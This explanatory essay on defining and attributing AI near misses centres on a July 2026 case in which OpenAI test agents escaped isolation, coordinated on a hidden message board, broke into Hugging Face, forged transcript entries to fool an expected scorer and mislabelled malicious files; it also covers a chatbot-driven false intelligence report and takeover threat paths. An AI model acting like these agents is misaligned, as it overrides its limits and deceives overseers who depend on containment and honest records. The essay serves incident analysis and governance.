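# Near misses in AI systems: how they could be detected, documented and attributed

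## What a near miss is and what has to be shown

A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not, because something stopped it or by luck. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, since people can learn much the same lesson from a near miss with far less harm. Researchers and regulators now apply the idea to artificial intelligence. This is harder than it looks because a near miss may leave no damage for investigators to examine and count, only records and an argument about what would have happened.

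An incident is an event in which harm occurred. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not any event has begun. A barrier is anything that can stop an event from ending in harm, such as a limit on access, an automated monitor or a human reviewer.

In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a study of how front-line staff report mistakes, a hospital nurse describes a hectic shift on which someone grabs a bag of intravenous fluid, goes to hang it, sees that it is the wrong one and puts it back. Suppose the ward keeps two fluids in similar bags on one shelf. The shelf is the hazard, even on nights when nobody touches it. The barrier is the habit of checking the bag before hanging it. Picking up the wrong bag and putting it back is a near miss. It would have been an incident if someone had hung the bag and made the patient ill. The nurse had heard that every such slip had to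 be reported, and objected that staff "would drown in paperwork". Another interviewee said that colleagues did not count a mistake as a near miss if they had a chance to fix it, so the people best placed to notice near misses may not think of them as events.

### Agents and the records they leave

The AI model behind a chatbot takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model connected to software tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, so that it can act over many steps. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe how a program around the model, called the scaffolding, assembles the model's input from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any tool results so far. When the model's output includes a request to use a tool, such as running a command, the scaffolding carries it out and adds the result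 to the next input. This repeats until the task ends.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI agent under evaluation, whose chain of thought showed a plan to cheat by skipping the tests its code had to pass. They also warn, citing the same research, that when developers penalised models for such reasoning, the models could learn to hide the behaviour. A chain of thought is therefore useful evidence of how an agent came to act, but it may not be reliable.

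A transcript is the stored record of one agent run, with its inputs, outputs, tool calls and any recorded reasoning. A log is a time-stamped record of events that a computer system writes automatically, and every machine the agent accesses may keep its own. When an agent acts on another system, the transcript may show the command it sent, but only the receiving computer's logs show everything the command did there. Ezell and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents seldom hold such records, because they depend on voluntary reports and developers may regard a chain of thought as sensitive.

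One of their cases shows how the four terms apply to an agent. In 2024 a user gave an agent remote command-line access to a computer, and the agent made unintended changes that left the computer unusable. The broad access was the hazard, and it existed before the agent did anything wrong. The event was an incident because the computer was damaged. If the scaffolding had required the user to approve each command, and the user had read and refused the damaging one, the approval step would have been a working barrier and the event would have been a near miss.

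### Three ways of drawing the line

Organisations that track AI failures define these terms differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection launched in November 2020, accepted reports of both harms and near harms from the start. Two years later it had a backlog of reports that described neither. For example, its editors had received at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints but were waiting for a known case of a misidentified Palestinian. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second type of record, the "issue", for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or come to light. An incident remained an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The paper took this distinction from computer security, which treats a known software weakness separately from an event in which that weakness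 exposes someone's data.

The database's current rules define "near" more strictly. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires that the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have produced harm, and that something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is near harm if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard then prevented the harm.

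*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "incident" only for events that lead to actual harm and "hazard" for anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses count as hazards, as do risks that have not yet produced any event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* applies the same definitions to the organisation's public tracker.

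*AI Incidents*, a brief by Dixon and Frase (2025) for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts from the OECD's wording but takes near misses out of the hazard category. It defines a near miss as an event that could have led to harm but failed to "by chance or was intercepted". *Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting*, a survey of health workers at a Ugandan hospital, similarly defines a near miss as a serious error that causes no injury because of chance or interception. Dixon and Frase use "AI incident" to cover both harms and near misses because they want mandatory reporting of both but think voluntary reporting may suit hazards better.

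Applied to the same four events, the definitions give different answers.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot injures a worker | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| A worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot in time | Incident (near harm) | Hazard | Near miss |
| The robot detects its own fault and shuts down | Usually not an incident | Hazard | Near miss |
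| A researcher finds a weakness in a type of model that nobody has exploited | Issue | Hazard | Hazard |

Only the injury gets the same label in every source, so totals of "AI incidents" from different sources cannot be compared. The AI Incident Database's rule also makes it harder to judge how well safeguards work, because it tends to leave out the cases in which they worked.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. In their scheme, a hazard inside a system becomes a "situation" once the system interacts with the outside world, and a situation can turn into a near miss or a harm event. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, still listed the boundary between an incident and a near miss as unsettled, and statutes add further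 definitions.

### When a small harm is a near miss for a larger one

One event can be both a near miss and an incident. On the OECD's scale, Perset and Aranda place the serious incident, which includes a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, above the ordinary incident. Above both is the disaster, which disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. They define a "serious hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, so an ordinary incident that does minor damage can also be a serious hazard.

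Break-ins by agents are the obvious candidates for near misses. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security reporting for agents, discusses cases in which agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A break-in already harms the system's owner, who has to investigate it and repair the damage. It may also be a near miss for something far worse, depending on what the agent could have reached from there, which can't be judged from the cost of repairs. Anyone who calls such an event a near miss has to say what it nearly led to. The broken computer of 2024 was plainly an incident for its owner, but the bare facts of the case don't make it a near miss for a catastrophe.

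### Stopped by a barrier or stopped by luck

Dixon and Frase illustrate the near miss with a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other car happens to be at the crossing. No barrier worked, so only chance prevented a collision. If the car's emergency braking had caught the error, the car would still have been undamaged, but the event would have been different because a barrier had worked.

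Aviation statistics classify near misses by what prevented the collision. Under *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*, guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, a near midair collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other or a crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics separates cases in which chance alone prevented the collision from cases in which the aircraft would probably have collided if neither pilot had acted. It has a third category for encounters in which direction and altitude made a collision improbable whatever the pilots did, and it leaves some events unclassified because nobody could determine which category applied.

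If a barrier stopped the event, investigators have learned that it worked once, under particular conditions. They can ask whether it would stop a slightly different event, and whether there was another barrier in case it failed. Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher who argues for a confidential reporting system for AI near misses modelled on aviation's, sees the main value in learning how people prevented a serious incident. If only luck prevented the harm, there is no successful intervention to learn from, but investigators have learned that every barrier on that path was missing or had failed, and that the same event could cause the harm another time.

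People are poor at telling the two apart. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied choices about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. All the near misses in their study were escapes by chance. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risk. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect and encouraged precautions. Sandman (2014), in *Interpreting Near Misses*, is less hopeful about the second interpretation. By his account of the same researchers' work, people who hear a near miss described as dumb luck take about as many precautions as people who have heard of no near miss.

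It is partly reasonable to be reassured by a near miss. Sandman points out that safety professionals usually have some idea of how many near misses of a given kind occur for each accident, so they can treat a rise in near misses as a warning. For somebody who does not know the ratio, each near miss that ends well is some evidence that the behaviour is fairly safe. Almost nobody knows the ratio for AI agents, since no widely adopted system of near-miss surveillance exists for AI, as Sidhu and colleagues report. Hindsight can cause the opposite error, making near misses seem stronger evidence of danger than they are. After a tank explodes, investigators find earlier near misses involving that tank, but they seldom check whether the tanks that never exploded had just as many. For the same reason, a list of alarming AI events does not by itself show that a disaster was close.

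### The five parts of the claim

The statement "this AI system nearly caused a catastrophe" combines five claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. What happened, up to the point where the event stopped.
2. By what path it could have gone on from there to the catastrophe.
3. What stopped it.
4. How likely the bad ending was at that point, given what had already gone wrong. This probability is the event's closeness.
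5. What the AI system contributed, as against the people and other software involved.

The car at the stop sign is a fairly simple case. Its recorded data can show that it did not stop. A crash required only another vehicle in the crossing, and none happened because the road was empty. How close the car came to a crash depends on the traffic, so the same failure is nearly harmless at three in the morning and very dangerous at rush hour. The AI contributed by missing the sign, although an overgrown hedge might have hidden it.

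Every part is harder to show when an agent breaks into a computer network, because the record may be spread across several organisations' logs and the path to catastrophe may have many steps, each of which needs evidence. Suppose an agent obtains a password for a power company's office network. To call this a near miss, someone has to show that a route existed from that network to the grid's controls and that the agent could have followed it. Without such a route, the event is only a break-in, even if the transcript is alarming.

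The reason the event stopped can be just as unclear. An agent may halt because a monitor caught it, or because its task ended or its computing budget ran out. A budget that somebody set to save money is not much of a safety barrier, and if only the budget prevented harm, that looks more like luck. How close the event came to harm also depends on the moment at which it is assessed. A blackout may be very unlikely before the agent has the password and quite likely after it has reached the control system, so a probability means little unless the report states which point in the sequence it applies to.

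Atherton and McGregor use a but-for test to decide whether an AI system contributed to a harm. They ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the system's action, output or omission. They caution that a system can count as a contributor without being solely responsible, and without anyone having proved a technical defect. Ezell and colleagues give an example with several causes, in which an agent reads hidden instructions on a web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. Somebody wrote the instructions, the developer's software failed to filter them out, and the model followed them.

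## An investigation with records: the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called the flag. OpenAI ran the test with some of its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

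The break-in was an incident, because it harmed Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets there, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. People disagree about whether it was also a near miss for something far worse. The case is a good test of what records can establish, because outsiders saw many of them. OpenAI published its 37-page report on August 26, and two research organisations published their own 91-page analysis the same day (Fortune, 2026).

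### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the break-in began on July 11. The dates below come from the company's technical report. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) had already given many of them nearly three weeks before that report, based on a talk by OpenAI at Black Hat, a security conference.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
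|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Training and testing continue |
| June 27 | A security tool flags agents probing the research network | On-call staff trace this to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Agent traffic brings down an internal software store, and responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the store offline, builds a new one and resumes testing on July 7 |
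| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by AI agents | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flags odd use of credentials inside OpenAI | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies work out that they are investigating the same event |

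OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on July 21. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, the company concedes that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen an agent use it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed warnings.

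The discovery on July 20 that OpenAI's agents were the attackers required records from both companies. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had traced to its agents. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 attack events, The Record reported, but when its staff tried to analyse them with leading AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work. For four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI held transcripts of the attack without knowing that its agents were responsible.

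### Whether the deleted messages survive

From May 12, the agents used the software store as a makeshift message board, leaving notes there for one another. OpenAI had provided the store only so that they could install packages. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI deleted these messages after the July 4 outage. OpenAI describes the loss as a side effect of rebuilding the store.

Copies of the old board probably exist. OpenAI says in its technical report that it "preserved" the old store's storage when it took the system offline on July 5. It also gives the minute the first message appeared and quotes the text, a request for a missing file. Those details could have come from the transcript of the agent that wrote the message, though, and OpenAI does not say outright that it still has the old board.

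The outside investigators did not examine the old board. They saw one transcript from before the wipe, in which an agent comes across a message board that other agents are using. OpenAI was training the research model behind the attack while the old board was up, so the missing messages might show what the model had learned about working with other agents before the July tests began.

### Tracing messages to their authors

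Three people conducted the outside inquiry. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control when their developers cannot trust them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits, though the original plan was for two days.

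The investigators had two main bodies of evidence. One was a copy of the new message board, which agents had started on July 8 after the rebuild. The investigators sorted and reassembled its 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, into more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. From this evidence they concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board by July 13, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant all of these agents to work in isolation from one another.

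OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts on the first visit and later some 200 more, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate what share of the relevant agents this selection contained, the investigators took 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of these to an agent. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. In a larger check, the company estimated that the selection covered roughly 30% of the activity.

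OpenAI then used a simpler rule and handed over the ExploitGym transcripts from July 7 to July 13 that contained the board's address. There were 1,196, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages, excluding files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the exact action that had written each one. It found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it identified an agent as the likely or certain author but could not find the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or was missing that part. It could not trace the remaining message.

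Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the board's messages that week, and that the transcripts capture slightly over 90% of the activity. The sample supports slightly more cautious figures. With 99 of 100 randomly drawn messages attributed to those agents, the true share could be as low as about 94.5% at the 95% confidence level. For the 93 messages traced to an exact action, the range is about 86% to 97%. Even the lower figures show far better coverage than in the first selection.

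Because the sample came from the main board, it can show how many of the agents that posted there are missing, but not how many agents took part without ever posting there. A larger sample from the board would not change this. The investigators found agents communicating by other routes, including outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the software store. Wijk and colleagues consider this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

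Tracing also changed the accepted account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had gone into its datasets looking for answers to the test. The messages and transcripts show that, within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. They believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

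### Gaps and false entries

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for single actions, which OpenAI said it could not recover in the time available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time, for instance by checking the date on its computer, and spaced the other actions evenly in between. They tested the method by hiding known times and predicting each one from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions fell within five minutes. However, stretches with many known times were overrepresented in the trials, and the worst prediction was about nine hours off. The order of the main events is secure, since OpenAI's logs also date many of them, but it may be impossible to say which of two agents had an idea first.

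Most transcripts also have small gaps. Some end before the agent stopped working. Others are missing a stretch because the agent's container, the isolated computer it worked in, was reset to an earlier state, which erased the agent's memory of its recent actions. By a separate estimate, resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what these agents did after finding the board.

The false entries are more troubling. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had tampered with the record, so that it shows output a command didn't produce or a command that never ran. The agents said they were trying to fool the scorer they expected, and Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent trying to fool people. All the false entries they found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but can't rule them out, because good forgeries would be hard to see.

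OpenAI's account appears to conflict with this. In its technical report, the company says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had given them as unredacted. Both could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI had not observed these cases. Neither report resolves the conflict. They came out on the same day, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

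Investigators found the false entries only on the third visit. An earlier search for deception had missed them, so if the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, investigators would have trusted the transcripts too much.

Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could by hand. The agents used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages. They overlooked a large amount of data while making one early chart, and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent was being deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless label.

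GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators say they cannot rule out that it lied to them, though they did not notice it doing so. Ordinary error is more likely, and it affects some of the best-known numbers. The figure of 700 attackers, for example, is an estimate from an AI classifier that searched the transcripts for signs of participation.

### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. That left out the first message boards, in May, and the days after July 13 up to July 19, when agents gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the security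 breach went, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. It limited verbatim quotations from the chains of thought to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version, and cut some of the background on how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also edited emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so they could not question it, and the events cannot be rerun with it.

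One critic, commenting on the published report, disputed the word "independent" in its title. The critic praised the investigators' work but argued that METR depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill for its free computing and for access to future incidents. In the critic's view, OpenAI gets the good publicity of an outside inquiry without the scrutiny.

METR took no payment for the work, but Wijk and colleagues write that the organisation relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they did not want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. They say these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions. They also praise OpenAI for sharing more data than it had first agreed to.

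The terms probably restricted the investigators' questions more harmfully than their findings. The investigators published findings that were awkward for OpenAI, and their own sampling exposed the weakness of the first set of transcripts. But shortly before the inquiry began, The Decoder reported, METR had said that such an investigation should cover the "motives" behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The agreed questions covered the agents' reasoning but not how training had given rise to it.

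### Which parts of the claim the records settle

The records establish what happened better than they establish the other four parts of a near-miss claim, at least in outline and for July 7 to July 13. The message board and the transcripts are separate evidence and largely agree, and Hugging Face's findings match them at several points. For the following week, the public has only OpenAI's account. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written, as The Peak reported, that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting hidden operations inside OpenAI after July 12. The evidence is too incomplete to rule this out, but that is not a sign that it happened. OpenAI says it removed the footholds it knew of, shut down the models concerned and began rebuilding the compromised systems.

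The records provide strong but limited evidence of the AI's contribution. They identify the models and show that the agents' instructions allowed only the specified weakness, and that agents often recognised the attack as out of bounds and joined in anyway. No person directed the attack, but people contributed in other ways. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. OpenAI had automated monitors that read chains of thought, but it did not run them on these tests. It is much less clear how much each factor contributed. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it reached this conclusion after using the incident to improve its monitors.

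It is hard to say what stopped the attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, so one barrier did work, but the attack had mostly faded by then. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents had stopped running all at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that an AI classifier had ranked as the most important coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut down many of the agents, but they do not know what it was. If it was a routine limit on the test, the attack lost its coordinators by luck.

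OpenAI staff did act on the July 19 alert, but slowly. The security tool raised it at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. Meanwhile, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine underlying the research cluster. Another event at OpenAI fits the definition of a near miss better than the break-in does. An agent planted a doctored software image in OpenAI's store under a trusted name, where other test runs could have picked it up. OpenAI found no evidence that any did, and it mentions no safeguard that prevented this, so the reason seems to have been luck.

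### How close it came to something worse

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra* that it might be the clearest warning shot "we ever get". In a post written in a personal capacity, she called it a major warning shot and said it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

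Cotra's figure measures a distance, not a probability. The scale runs from the kind of cheating that AI companies had reported six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test so that it would pass, to a takeover that begins with agents gaining control of the AI company itself. She placed the July events more than halfway along it because of their scope and because the agents cooperated, pursued ambitious projects and tried to cover their tracks.

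She later explained the steps she had in mind. After another jump of the same size, agents might try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which she expects them to be capable of within about six months. They could then draw newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could come to control how future models are built. By then governments and armed forces might depend on those models. The six months apply only to the first step, though some readers thought she was predicting a takeover in that time.

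Cotra's estimate is of a distance, which is different from closeness as a probability. Her estimate could be entirely right even if the chance that the July attack itself would end in takeover was close to zero. By her own account, something more had to change before a takeover, and she notes that the agents were not trying very hard to hide or to plan for the long term.

Other observers see a familiar kind of failure. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, stresses the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf told Common Dreams that very few people understand the limits of sandboxing, or running software in a sealed environment. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay on AI policy, argues that little about the hack was new and asks why it made such an impression.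 Some are also suspicious of OpenAI's motives. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins calls the company's first statement more a PR announcement than an apology.

Much in the records supports this view. The agents could reach a shared service with its own internet connection. They used passwords that people had left exposed online, and staff had seen warnings and let the tests continue. OpenAI agrees that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", but adds that the agents also found several previously unknown flaws, which makes the failure less ordinary than a simple security lapse.

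A failure of isolation explains how the agents got out but not what they did afterwards. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few refused, but a search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none alerted anyone. Cotra is concerned about this behaviour, which better isolation would have contained but not changed.

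The transcripts are also evidence against the darker reading. The agents were trying to get a passing score, for themselves or for one another. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues found that agents rarely seemed to be trying to avoid detection by people. In the clearest examples, agents put misleading labels on malicious files to get them past Hugging Face rather than OpenAI.

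So the records show some of what Cotra's path requires, such as large-scale cooperation and control over part of the company's own systems. They also show a faint version of one model helping another. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control. The public record contains no sign of a lasting aim beyond the test or of a sustained effort to hide from OpenAI's staff, and the path requires both. But no outsider has reported examining the records from the week when agents had the most power inside OpenAI.

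Nobody has published a probability that the July events would have ended in a takeover or any other named catastrophe. An estimate would have to start from what these agents would have done with more time and access, a question the inquiry's terms excluded.

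## Accounts from witnesses: the Chinese ship report and nuclear close calls

The outside investigators at OpenAI could check what people told them against transcripts and logs. More often, the public hears of a close call only from people who were there, and the records stay closed. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on September 18, 2026, is an account of this kind. It describes an episode from that spring, during the US war with Iran. With the help of an AI chatbot, an analyst produced a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept the ship.

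### What CNN's sources described

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and had asked the chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's story. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) observes that this format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

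CNN cited four unnamed people, but not all of them confirmed every detail, according to the long extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). All four said the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report and found the error. The story's most quoted words, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", came from a single source.

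Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence originated, responded to CNN's questions. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP, the news agency whose report The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Press coverage up to late October contains no official confirmation or denial.

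Members of Congress have taken the account seriously without adding to it. Within days, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for investigations by inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies. The senators cited a public report and wrote of a "potential" AI hallucination (a chatbot's confident invention), so their request does not confirm the account, even though Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. The news agency IANS noted in *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) that nothing they released independently established the failure. On October 29, two senior House Democrats wrote that the episode "could have easily precipitated a war with China", as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Here too, the only source given for the episode is CNN's story.

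Other outlets also exaggerated the story as they repeated it. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in China's Global Times, attributed the remark about almost starting a war to CNN's "sources", in the plural. TechSpot's headline, *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*, stated the remark as fact, and the line below it described a planned interception as a near attack. All these articles rely on the same four people, so they count as one piece of evidence.

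### Nearly a boarding, or nearly a war

CNN's account contains two near-miss claims, that US forces nearly boarded the ship and that they nearly started a war with China. The evidence for one is much better than for the other.

| Part of the claim | US forces nearly boarded the ship | The US nearly started a war |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Supported in outline by four unnamed sources | The same |
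| The path to harm | Supported: forces were preparing to board | One source's remark and a general warning by CNN |
| What stopped it | Supported: officials checked the report | The same check, but nobody knows what else might have prevented a war |
| How likely the harm was | Probably high, but no source gives a figure | No evidence |
| What the AI contributed | Supported by the sources' description, not by the chatbot's output | The same |

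The boarding is a believable near miss because several people described a specific operation and agreed on the order of events. How close it came to happening is still uncertain. Forces often prepare for operations that commanders never approve, and the published accounts do not show whether anyone had given the final order. The aircraft in the air may have been there to watch the ship.

It is also unclear from the account why officials looked at the report again. They may have been following a rule that required them to check the sources behind any report before acting on it, in which case a barrier worked, though very late. But if one officer happened to have doubts, luck played a larger part, and the next false report might not be caught. Schuler adds that, according to CNN, the military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

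The error itself is partly unclear. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Officials evidently concluded that the report was wrong, but they may have identified the real cargo or only found that the intelligence did not support the claim. Attribution depends partly on whether the chatbot invented the components, misread an ambiguous document or accurately repeated a bad source. The second use of AI or the analyst's own editing might also have made the error worse, for example by removing words of caution.

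For a war to start, the boarding party would still have had to go aboard, China would have had to respond with force or some other serious measure, and both governments would have had to let the conflict grow. CNN wrote only that any operation against a Chinese vessel "could have risked" an armed conflict. So far as the coverage shows, its sources described no Chinese warships nearby and no orders for what to do if the crew resisted.

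An earlier case in which the United States acted against a Chinese ship on false intelligence suggests that a war was far from certain. In 1993 it accused the Yinhe, a cargo ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed the ship for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, where inspectors found no such chemicals. China protested angrily, but there was no fighting. The comparison is imperfect because the Yinhe was inspected by agreement in peacetime, whereas the 2026 operation would have been an armed boarding during a war.

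### The records that would settle each claim

Most of the documents that could settle the first claim would be American:

- the analyst's query, with any intelligence attached to it, and the chatbot's full output
- each draft of the report, showing what the analyst and the second use of AI changed
- the orders to prepare the boarding, and the flight records of the aircraft
- the message that prompted officials to check the report, and the order to stand down, with the time and the reason

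The query, output and drafts would show what the AI contributed. The orders and messages would show how far the operation had gone and whether a routine check or a personal doubt stopped it. It is not publicly known whether all of these records survive. Wilkinson reports that, under guidance from the US National Archives, agencies should keep a record of their AI use and its results when they rely on them for decisions. But agencies judge for themselves when a use of AI meets that condition. A report that sent armed personnel towards a foreign ship would seem to meet it easily, though an analyst typing a first question into a chatbot may not have thought that the question did.

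For the second claim, investigators would also need the boarding party's rules for using force, the positions of Chinese naval vessels and both militaries' plans for a clash at sea. Some of this information is in Beijing. Even the complete files of both governments could only narrow the range of likely Chinese responses, because the boarding never took place and nobody had to decide how to respond.

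### Nuclear close calls after the files opened

Historians have had decades to compare accounts of nuclear false alarms with documents. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, staff had checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing. The screens were showing data from a simulated attack that had entered the live warning system.

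On June 3, 1980, the warning screens again showed a missile attack that wasn't happening. This time the number of incoming missiles kept changing, and the displays at different headquarters did not match. Bomber crews started their engines before officers concluded that the warning was false. NORAD kept the equipment in the same configuration to catch the fault, which returned three days later. Engineers traced it to a failing 46-cent computer chip that put twos in place of zeros in the missile count.

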